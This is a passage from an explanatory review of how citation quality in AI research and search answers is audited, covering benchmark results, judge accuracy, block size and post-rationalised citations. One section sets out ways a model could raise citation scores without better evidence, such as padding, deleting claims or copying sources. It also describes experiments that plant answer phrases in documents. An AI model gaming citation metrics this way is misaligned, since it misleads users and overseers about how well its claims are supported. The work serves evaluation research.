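| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always worked and the pages it cited were nearly always on topic, but fewer than half of its citations passed the support test. Matching sources to sentences by topic would produce this pattern. The three open models generally did worse and often failed to produce a report with citations.

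Several choices may have made support look worse than it was. The judge gave no credit when it was uncertain, and Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a four-sentence passage has one citation at the end, and the source supports only the last sentence, the citation passes once and fails three times. It would have no failures if it applied only to the last sentence.

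Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for two models. With GPT-5.4, the share of citations that passed the support test fell from 79% to 46% between 2 and 10 calls, and to 17% at 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% over the whole range. The shares of citations with working links and with on-topic pages both stayed above 92%. The average drop in support, which they report as about 42%, is in percentage points. The relative drops were 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude.

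They attribute the decline to information overload, since a model with more documents can more easily mix them up. The experiment makes this plausible but does not separate overload from other possible causes. More searching may also lead to more ambitious reports with claims that are harder to support, or to longer passages per marker, which would score worse under the rule for assigning markers.

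The biomedical benchmark *OpenBioRQ* distinguishes sources that partly support a claim from those that do not support it at all. It first confirmed that the cited works existed, then used a language model to compare each one with the claim citing it.

| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
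| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

Partial support was the most common result overall, so the failure rate depends heavily on whether it counts as a pass. Of these real citations, 63% fail if only full support passes, and 16% fail if partial support also passes. A second judge, Claude Opus, put the latter figure at 11%. GLM-5.1's results come from 97 citations and could change a lot with a larger sample.

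Commercial research agents scored better in other audits. Rao and colleagues cite results from an evaluation method called FACT, in which the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. They also cite DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search assistant Perplexity, where the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tasks, systems and definitions of a good citation all differ, so these figures do not show that some companies' products are far more reliable than others.

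The medical project SourceCheckup tested whether the sources cited in chatbots' answers supported the statements in them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that SourceCheckup found valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval. The article adds that a source can support a statement and still be inadequate, for example because it is out of date or covers a different group of patients.

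An unreliable source may fully support a false statement, so *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scored credibility separately from support when it tested four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited non-credible ones most often.

A correct answer does not guarantee good citations either. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5's references on an orthopaedic examination were unreliable even when its answer was right and its reasoning otherwise sound. *OpenBioRQ* likewise found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, but it does not claim that the two are independent.

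### Unsupported sentences and unsupporting citations

Published rates often combine different faults. The figure of one third for GPT-5's orthopaedic references, for example, includes both invented and misdescribed sources. It is also common to confuse sentences that have no support with citations that do not support their sentences.

Suppose an answer has ten sentences that need a source. Six of them have one citation each, and four of those citations support their sentences. Then 60% of the sentences are unsupported, but only 33% of the citations fail to support their sentences. If the model deletes the two bad citations, every remaining citation supports its sentence, but 60% of the sentences are still unsupported. A headline could give either 60% or 33% as the share of the original answer that its sources do not support.

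*Beyond Single-shot Writing* counts claims, claims with a citation, supported claims and citations separately, which distinguishes missing citations from citations that don't support their claims. When one agent, Sonar DR, revised its reports after reflecting on them, 68% of the new versions had no citations. Such a report has no unsupporting citations, but it also gives no source for any of its claims. Another agent, LC ODR, wrote more claims after reflection without a matching increase in supported ones, so a larger share of its report lacked support.

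The same citations can also produce different error rates, depending on which sentences are counted. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) audits three open-source research systems in which several agents divide the work. It samples about 200 sentences per agent and discards those that need no citation, such as remarks on how the report is organised, so its error rates cover only sentences that should have a source. Auditing each agent separately can also show whether an error arose when one agent summarised a page or when another wrote the final report.

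### Placing markers inside a sentence

Putting each marker directly after the claim it supports makes misplaced citations easier to detect. In the example of the cups, one marker would follow "glass" and the other two would follow "plastic". *ALiiCE* scores such answers by using the sentence's grammar to split it into one claim for each group of markers, here "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic". It then compares each claim only with the sources cited for it.

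Scoring the whole sentence at once can be too lenient, because a source cited in one place may make up for a missing citation elsewhere in the sentence. It can also be too strict. In one example in *ALiiCE*, one source supports both claims in a sentence and another supports only the second claim. A sentence-level method treats the second source as redundant, even though it supports the claim it is attached to.

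GPT-3.5, one of three models tested in 2024, answered a set of questions from an online forum. For its answers with citation markers inside sentences, sentence-level scoring gave 48.1% for citation recall and 44.2% for citation precision, while *ALiiCE* gave 40.1% and 50.0%. The models rarely placed markers inside sentences unless the examples prompted them to, and in one setting only 8% of GPT-3.5's answers had any there. Current models may behave differently.

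### How much text a citation should point to

Citations also vary in how precisely they locate the evidence in a source. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that models cite better when they can point to several sentences at once rather than only one.

They split documents into numbered blocks of *k* sentences, with *k* ranging from 1 to 32. Four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answered 585 questions and cited the blocks by number. The models always had the complete document, so only the size of the blocks changed. A language model then judged what share of the cited blocks contained relevant information (precision) and whether the blocks together supported the statement (recall). The final score, called F1, combines the two:

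F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Larger blocks contain more text, which could give them an unfair advantage, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. A statement that cites eight one-sentence blocks belongs in the same group as one that cites a single eight-sentence block.

The best block size was larger than the smallest available in all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, and it was four or eight sentences in 12 of them. Moving from the smallest size to the best one raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. In one example, a model correctly answered a question about Alberic III but cited only the sentence that named him. The relationship in question appeared in the next sentences, and a larger block would have included both.

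Such near misses affect how to interpret audits of deployed systems. A web link points to a whole page, so an audit that searches the page for support won't penalise a model that picked the wrong sentence on it. A system that cites individual sentences could score worse even if it found the same evidence.

Larger blocks score better partly because a block counts as relevant if any of it is relevant, which is more likely for 16 sentences than for two. Among the 120-billion-parameter model's statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with 16-sentence blocks. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not benefit from this leniency and fell at the largest block size in 14 of the 16 combinations. The drop shows that very large blocks make citations worse, but it is weaker evidence that very small ones do.

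The comparison also equalises the amount of text but not the number of citations. In four of five groups, the 70-billion-parameter model scored best at a block size where every statement cited exactly one block. In the group with 8 to 15 cited sentences, the comparison is between 1,077 statements that each cited one eight-sentence block and 339 that each cited about ten separate sentences. A model may scatter its citations when a statement is unusually hard to support, which would lower the score for small blocks. This can't explain the whole difference, because F1 still rose from 0.40 to 0.68 in the remaining group, where statements cited about five blocks each at the best block size.

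The best block size depends on the task. For the same model and the group with 16 to 31 sentences, summaries of government reports scored best with blocks of 16 sentences, while questions that required connecting facts across documents scored best with blocks of four. Wang and colleagues chose a block size for each type of task on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The chosen sizes raised F1 by 16% to 30% over single sentences, so developers could get much of the benefit without knowing the best size for each question.

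Block size can reverse a ranking of models. In the group with 16 to 31 sentences, the largest of the four models came last with two-sentence blocks and first with sixteen-sentence blocks. A benchmark that allows only one block size may therefore favour models that perform well at that size.

Whether larger blocks help readers is still an open question. Short citations are supposed to save readers time, but models that had to cite single sentences in the group with 8 to 15 cited about nine per statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. Wang and colleagues checked 200 statements by hand. When blocks had one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond the cited text, and when blocks had 16 or more, they often had to search for the relevant part. They describe this as an impression and propose measuring how long readers take to check a citation and how often they succeed.

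## Citation recall and precision, and how often they are right

Having people read every cited source takes too long for a large audit, let alone for a training run that samples several answers to each question. Researchers therefore usually have a model judge whether a source supports a sentence. How useful the resulting score is depends on how it combines these judgments and how often they are right.

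Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark whose scoring method later studies often reuse or adapt. It measures citation recall and citation precision much as Liu and colleagues did, but uses an entailment model called TRUE instead of human graders. For example, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, reused both scores to test a model they had trained to quote its sources, and added the F1 score that combines them.

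### From cited passages to two scores

ALCE gives a model a question and a few numbered 100-word passages. The model writes an answer and puts the numbers of the supporting passages after each sentence. A program then scores the answer in three steps.

1. It splits the answer into sentences and, for each one, joins the text of all the passages the sentence cites.
2. It asks the entailment model whether the joined text implies the sentence.
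3. If so, it removes the sentence's citations one at a time to find any that contribute nothing.

Let *C* stand for the passages that sentence *s* cites. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the entailment model finds that the text implies the sentence, and 0 if it does not. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

A citation *c* is irrelevant if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

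In other words, the passage does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without any help. Finally,

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

The answer's citation recall is the average of recall(s) over its sentences, and its citation precision is the average of precision(c) over its citations.

A passage that fully supports the sentence never counts as irrelevant, even if another passage supports it too. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. A passage that supports only half of the sentence also counts as relevant if no other cited passage covers that half. The formula requires a recall of 1 because the removal test can't identify irrelevant citations for a sentence without full support. Whichever citation the program removes, the rest still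 fail to support the sentence, so none would count as irrelevant.

In the leaf answer, the textbook chapter implies sentence A, so the sentence's recall is 1. Sentence B has a recall of 0 because it cites only the invented article, which has no text. Sentence C also has a recall of 0 because the article on sugar maples and the leaflet on chlorophyll, even together, do not support its claim about dry years. Averaging the three gives a citation recall of 1/3. Citation precision is 1/4 because only one of the four citations belongs to a fully supported sentence. If sentence A also cited the article on sugar maples, recall would stay at 1/3, but precision would drop to 1/5.

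When every sentence has exactly one citation, citation recall and precision are always equal, because removing the only citation leaves nothing to support the sentence. In one of ALCE's tests, ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Both scores were 26.7%. Precision adds information only when some sentences have several citations or none.

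### What each check catches

ALCE defines a citation as a pointer to a passage in a fixed collection, so a model taking this test can cite the wrong passage but cannot invent one. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model would avoid inventing sources if it had to supply its own.

To use the two scores on answers with open-ended references, a developer has to fetch each source and decide how to score those that can't be fetched. Treating the invented article as an empty text gave the precision of 1/4. If the program dropped every source it could not fetch, precision would be 1/3, and the invented article would not have lowered it. But treating every failed download as an empty text also penalizes valid citations, because many real pages block automated visitors.

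The table below shows which checks catch which kinds of false citation, assuming an invented source counts as an empty text and the entailment model makes no mistakes.

| False citation | Counting grader | Existence check | Citation recall | Citation precision | Whole-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Unsupporting | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
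| Misplaced | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Post-rationalised | No | No | No | No | No |

Citation recall misses a bad citation when the sentence also cites a source that supports it. The whole-answer check pools all the cited sources, so it misses a bad citation when any of them supports the claim. Citation precision catches every kind of bad citation except post-rationalised ones, which can't be detected by comparing a sentence with a source. It does not distinguish an invented source from a real one that fails to support the sentence, so a developer who wants to know which is more common also needs to check whether each source exists.

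Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, gave models five search results for each Chinese search query and asked for a summary with citations. They scored each sentence against the documents it cited and then, to measure how much a looser check can miss, against whichever of the five supported it.

| Model | Supported by the cited documents | Supported by any of the documents |
|---|---|---|
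| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| ChatGPT | 75.1% | 84.7% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 52.3% | 76.2% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 9.8% | 73.4% |

A sentence that passes only the looser test has evidence among the search results but does not cite it properly. ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model, mostly wrote sentences that the search results supported, but its citations were nearly useless. The looser test is slightly easier to pass than a whole-answer check because it includes documents that the summary never cites. All four models are now old, so the figures illustrate what a whole-answer check can miss but don't show how well current models cite.

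### Agreement with human readers

To find out how often ALCE is right, Gao and colleagues paid annotators to judge a random sample of answers from three systems. For each sentence, the annotators decided whether the cited passages together fully supported it, and whether each passage supported it fully, partially or not at all.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE's verdict matches the annotators' | 85.1% | 77.6% |
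| Cohen's kappa | 0.698 | 0.525 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement. By this measure, verdicts on individual citations are clearly less reliable than verdicts on whole sentences.

ALCE's averages match the annotators' much better than its individual verdicts do. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, citation recall was 74.7% by the annotators' verdicts and 75.3% by ALCE's. Errors in opposite directions cancel out when a study averages over many sentences, so ALCE can compare two systems fairly well even though it misjudges about one sentence in seven. Errors cancel out less in a reward, because it scores each answer separately.

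The test for irrelevant citations is the weakest part. It caught 75.6% of the citations that the annotators considered irrelevant, but only 66.1% of the citations it flagged were irrelevant. If a developer automatically deleted every flagged citation, about a third of the deleted citations would be useful ones.

### Support for part of a sentence

Many of the wrong flags arise because the entailment model detects only full support. Suppose the sentence "Sugar maples turn earlier in dry years and lose their leaves sooner" cites three studies, two that report the early colour and one that reports the early leaf fall. If the program removes either colour study, the other two studies still support the whole sentence, so it flags both colour studies as irrelevant. Precision is 1/3, although each study supports part of the sentence. Deleting both flagged citations would leave the claim about colour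 without a source.

Liu and colleagues' rule for human graders avoids this mistake. A source that partly supports a sentence counts as precise if the citations together support the whole sentence and none of them does so alone, so all three studies count as precise. Gao and colleagues could not automate this rule because they knew of no model that could identify partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

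The entailment model also gives no credit for partial support. If the sentence cites only one study of early colour, its recall is 0, the same as if it had cited an unrelated page. A policy trained on this score would gain nothing by replacing an irrelevant source with one that supports half the sentence.

Deng and colleagues dealt with partial support by splitting each sentence into smaller claims and checking them separately. They tested their program on summaries to which people had added citations. Splitting raised the share of human-cited documents that the program found from 73.4% to 82.3%. People agreed with 81.7% of the program's own citations either way. But splitting can lose content. For about 8% of sentences, the smaller claims together did not imply the original sentence, according to the entailment model. If the lost part was the unsupported part, the sentence could pass when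 it should not.

An entailment model can also fail to recognize that a source fully supports a claim. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked experts in 32 fields to write questions from their own work and then judge the answers of six systems. The researchers compared these judgments with the output of TRUE, the same model that ALCE uses.

| | Claims it approved that experts also approved | Claims experts approved that it also approved |
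|---|---|---|
| TRUE as published | 88% | 38% |
| TRUE after training on the experts' judgments | 82% | 91% |

The published model was usually right when it approved a claim, but it rejected most of the claims that the experts considered fully supported. Some rejections came from a lack of background knowledge. One answer recommended baking soda or calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water, and its source recommended alkalis in general and baking soda in particular. The expert accepted the citation, knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali, but the model rejected it. The model also often erred on claims that combined several sources. Malaviya and colleagues also shortened long sources to the two sentences that best matched the claim, which may have removed some of the evidence.

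These errors did not affect all systems equally. A perfect evaluator would approve every claim that the experts had judged fully supported. TRUE approved about 78% of these claims when GPT-4 had read Google results before answering, but only 24% when GPT-4 had answered first and a program had added Google results afterwards. Comparing the two designs using TRUE alone would greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

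Training on the experts' judgments fixed most of the cases where the model missed support, but the model also approved more bad citations. For every 100 claims with full support, the original model would approve 38 of them, along with about 5 claims that lacked full support. The retrained model would approve 91, along with about 20 that lacked full support. An auditor would probably prefer the retrained model because it makes far fewer errors overall. The choice is harder when the model's approvals are used as a reward, because training can reinforce every unsupported claim the model approves.

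### Four categories instead of two

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built a benchmark called CAQA to test whether evaluators can distinguish kinds of failure. It has about 161,000 examples in four categories:

- **Supportive:** the source contains everything needed for the answer.
- **Partially supportive:** the source lacks some of the facts needed. For example, an answer names the actor who played Patrick in a film, but the source mentions only that he starred in it.
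- **Contradictory:** the source leads to a different answer.
- **Irrelevant:** the source has no facts from which to infer the answer.

They generated the examples from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. For a supportive source, they used the links that lead to an answer. They deleted some of those links to make a partially supportive source, replaced the answer with something else of the same type to make a contradictory one, and chose unrelated links to make an irrelevant one. ChatGPT then turned the links into ordinary text.

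Partial support was the hardest category for most of the untrained models. The table gives the results for GPT-4, which did best on that category. The F1 score combines the share of a category's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category.

| Category | F1 without examples | F1 with a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 0.771 | 0.794 |
| Partially supportive | 0.456 | 0.520 |
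| Contradictory | 0.745 | 0.728 |
| Irrelevant | 0.473 | 0.653 |

The models often labelled partial support as full support, apparently because the same key words appeared in the answer and the source. In 200 partially supportive examples, human annotators found that the sources supported 58% of the individual facts, while GPT-4 labelled 84% as supported. TRUE tends to make the opposite mistake, rejecting good citations. GPT-4's kind of error is more dangerous in a training reward, because a policy can earn full credit for sentences that go beyond their sources.

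These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer judges may do much better. A high score on one benchmark can also be misleading. After training on CAQA, whose examples are artificial, small open models scored above 0.9 in all four categories. But one of them, Vicuna-13B, scored only 0.38 overall, and 0.24 for partial support, on 215 real examples from ALCE that the researchers had labelled by hand.

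### One evaluator, different datasets

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers on four datasets in which people had marked whether a source supported a sentence. They measured AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

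The table shows three of the scorers and Claude Opus 4.8, which was used as a judge. The entailment model is a standard model trained on general text. MiniCheck is built to check claims against documents, and BERTScore only measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning.

| Dataset | Entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
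| LFQA | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but barely better than chance on LFQA, which has long answers. No single scorer was close to the best on all four datasets.

Long sources may partly explain the failure on LFQA, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Sources average 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, and the same entailment model again scored highest on another dataset with long answers but short sources. However, doubling the amount of text it could read did not help on LFQA. When the researchers compared only sources of similar length, it still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA.

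The scorer with the best average on past datasets may not do well on a new one. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.172 below that of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. The gap was only 0.044 when they always used MiniCheck. They recommend having people label a sample of the data at hand and using those labels to choose a scorer.

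The study's eight scorers did not include TRUE, which ALCE uses, so the sharp drop on LFQA does not show that ALCE's verdicts are unreliable there. The study also measured verdicts only on single sentences, so it does not show whether a different scorer would change the ranking of whole systems.

### Current language models as judges

Recent audits mostly use large language models to judge whether sources support the claims that cite them, and several have compared the models' verdicts with people's. The table gives two percentages for a model if two people checked its verdicts. The last two rows give the range of accuracy across the four datasets in Ding and colleagues' study.

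| Judge | Material | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claims from AI search | 90.2% and 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claims from AI search | 82.4% and 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Clinical claims with quotations | 91.4% and 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Four datasets | 58% to 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Four datasets | 63% to 88% |

The results for AI search come from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), in which two annotators labelled separate samples of about 100 claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator much more often than with the other. It rejected as overstated 12 claims that the first annotator accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, and in the first annotator's sample it passed 14 unsupported claims and rejected 6 supported ones. Some apparent judge errors are therefore disagreements about how far a claim may go beyond its source.

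*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the source of the clinical result, required models to back up medical claims with word-for-word quotations. The judge chose between full support, partial support and neither. Two annotators reviewed 70 of its verdicts, and one of them agreed with the judge at least as often as the two agreed with each other. Whenever an annotator disagreed with the judge, the judge was stricter, so neither annotator overruled any of its 30 verdicts of full support.

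That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a judge as a reward, since it suggests that unsupported claims seldom get full credit and that recognising partial support is easier than it was for GPT-4. But 30 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and a short quotation is much easier to check than a whole web page.

Ding and colleagues got less reassuring results when they had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each label 160 items, 40 from each dataset. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with the human labels (kappa about 0.47). On Stanford-GenSearch, they agreed with each other even more closely (0.90), although they often differed from people. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The human labels may also contain mistakes, particularly in ExpertQA, where every method did poorly.

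When Claude Opus 4.8 gave scores instead of labels, it avoided the entailment model's near-random results on LFQA. But it was not the best scorer on every dataset, it cost about 100 times as much, and it could score the same item differently on another run. It also returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items, and counting these as 0.5 lowered its range from 0.73–0.92 to 0.71–0.89. The test may understate what it can do, because it was given at most 1,500 characters of each source, which is probably less than the average LFQA source.

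### How a judge's errors change the result

Let *S* be the true share of sentences with support, *t* the share of supported sentences that the judge passes, and *f* the share of unsupported sentences that it passes. The audit then reports

measured support = t × S + f × (1 − S).

Suppose that 80% of sentences are supported by their citations. A strict judge that passes 90% of supported sentences and 5% of unsupported ones would report 73%. A lenient judge that passes 98% of supported sentences and 30% of unsupported ones would report about 84%. Two audits of the same answers could differ by about 11 points only because they used different judges.

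If the auditor has estimated *t* and *f* from sentences labelled by people, it is possible to correct the result:

S = (measured support − f) ÷ (t − f).

For the strict judge, this gives (0.73 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80, the true share. The correction works only while *t* and *f* stay the same, and training against the judge can raise *f*.

### Raising the scores without better evidence

Even a perfect judge can give useless answers high scores, because recall and precision measure only whether the cited text supports what the model wrote. The model could raise both of the leaf answer's scores in several ways.

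| Version of the answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Citations removed from sentences B and C | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Same, if the program skips uncited sentences | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Sentences B and C deleted | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Seven easy sentences added, each citing the textbook | 8/10 | 8/11 |
| Three sentences copied from the textbook, each citing it | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Deleting sentences B and C may improve the answer by removing claims the model could not support. But the answer then no longer explains the red leaves, and neither score reflects that. Adding seven simple sentences about chlorophyll raises both scores while leaving the invented article in place.

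Gao and colleagues tested copying on a set of factual questions. One method returned the top search result word for word and cited it, and another returned only the result's first two sentences. ALCE also scores fluency, by comparing the answer with human-written text, and correctness, by checking whether the answer contains known answers to the question.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Fluency | Correctness |
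|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 99.4% | 99.4% | 20.8 | 35.1 |
| First two sentences | 98.7% | 98.7% | 67.2 | 18.9 |

ChatGPT's normal answers had a citation recall of only 73.6%, and scored 66.6 for fluency and 40.4 for correctness. Gao and colleagues conclude that their three kinds of measure together resist these shortcuts. But the defence is narrow, because the copied passage loses mainly on fluency and the two copied sentences mainly on correctness. An open-ended research question may have no list of known answers with which to measure correctness.

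A model can also end up copying without anyone intending it. Deng and colleagues trained several models on summaries that people had checked. mT5-Large, a small model, had the highest share of sentences with support somewhere in the search results, at 90.3%. They found this was mainly because it copied its input instead of summarising what was relevant to the query.

ALCE gives every uncited sentence a recall of 0, so leaving out citations does not help a model's score. But this rule also penalises sentences that need no source, such as "There are several reasons for this". Deng and colleagues therefore excuse an uncited sentence if cited sentences in the summary imply it, which means the claim has to appear at least once with a source that the program can check. They warn that the rule would be easy to exploit if uncited sentences counted too. A model could write "Maples turn early after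 a dry summer" and later "After a dry summer, maples turn early", both without a citation. Each sentence implies the other, so the program would excuse both and never check the claim.

Selecting answers by their citation score can also inflate that score, even when nobody is trying to game it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as measured by ALCE. Annotators then judged the selected answers, as they had judged ChatGPT's ordinary ones.

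| Citation recall | Ordinary answers | Best of four | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, ALCE | 75.3% | 83.9% | 8.6 |
| Factual questions, annotators | 74.7% | 79.3% | 4.6 |
| Forum questions, ALCE | 52.8% | 63.0% | 10.2 |
| Forum questions, annotators | 50.8% | 59.7% | 8.9 |

The selected answers were better, but the annotators confirmed only about half of the gain on the factual questions and most of it on the forum questions. The rest probably came from picking answers that the entailment model had overrated. The samples were small, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Choosing the best of four answers also selects less strongly than a training run, which repeatedly reinforces high-scoring answers.

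## Citations that are correct but were not used

A model can have perfect citation recall and precision without ever using its sources. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025 version), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation correct but not faithful if the source supports the sentence but the model did not rely on it.

### Why support scores miss the difference

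Recall and precision compare only the source text with the sentence, so a citation scores the same whether the model took the fact from the source or from its training. A more accurate judge would not detect the difference, because the source supports the sentence in both cases.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support a statement corroborative and sources that caused the model to write it contributive. A corroborative source would support the statement equally well if a different model had written it. The paper looks for contributive sources in a model's training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to the documents in the model's input.

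The word "faithfulness" is confusing because many papers use it to mean only that the documents support the answer. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, measure how often models contradict the documents or add information the documents do not support. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also use it to mean agreement with the retrieved evidence. A model could do well on such a measure by answering every question from memory, as long as the documents agreed with its answers.

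### Planting an answer in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG. They gave it 1,444 real questions answerable from Wikipedia, with five retrieved documents for each.

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites documents 1 and 2.
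2. The researchers copy the cited phrase, here just the actor's name, to the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its input.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer and the model cites the altered document for it, the citation counts as post-rationalised.

In this example, the altered document was Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" added after an unfinished sentence. The model cited the speech along with documents 1 and 2. The researchers tried three kinds of document.

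| Altered document | Tests | Phrase appeared again | Altered document cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The share leaves out tests in which the phrase did not appear again, since there was then no matching citation to compare.

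The widely quoted figure of "up to 57%" is the highest of these three results. It measures how often Command R+ cited a document after someone had planted the answer in it, not how often its ordinary citations are post-rationalised. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) omits this condition and repeats the figure as a general rate for current RAG systems.

The experiment is also better evidence of how the model chooses citations than of where it gets its answers. Command R+ may well have read the actor's name in documents 1 and 2 and then cited Nixon's speech because it contained the same words. In that case the third citation would be worthless, but it wouldn't show that the answer came from memory.

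A phrase planted in a relevant document might provide some support for the claim. If an article discusses the character Apollo Creed and ends with the stray words "Carl Weathers", a reader could reasonably guess the connection. Wallat and colleagues checked this for the 273 relevant documents that the model had cited. The model produced the phrase again in 57 cases when given only the altered document, and in 111 when given all the documents it had originally cited. The researchers conclude that most altered documents did not contain the claim. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the model produced the phrase only 41% of the time even with all the original sources.

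### One sentence in seven

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source. A program chose the words to plant by taking the four consecutive words in the model's sentence with the most letters.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

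The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them.

In the main version of the test, the second rate is zero by design. The researchers add words to a passage that the model did not cite for the sentence in question. Removing those words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picks the most likely next word. When the researchers instead used a passage from another question, they had to measure this rate. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

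The control matters most when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If a citation of this passage anywhere in the new answer counts, the rate is 79% to 90%. Without the planted words it is 100%, because the researchers selected passages the model had cited, so the high raw rate doesn't measure the effect of planting. If only citations on the matching sentence count, the effect is 11 to 20 percentage points.

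Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The agents learned to search, read and answer through reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching the reference answer. One of them, R-Search, was also rewarded for steps in its search. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage in the main version of the test.

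| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the original model's rate on Wikipedia questions at roughly one in seven. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The much lower rate on RAGTruth could be due to its web pages or its longer answers. Like the 57%, these rates measure how often a model follows planted words, so they do not show that one in seven of the original model's ordinary citations is post-rationalised.

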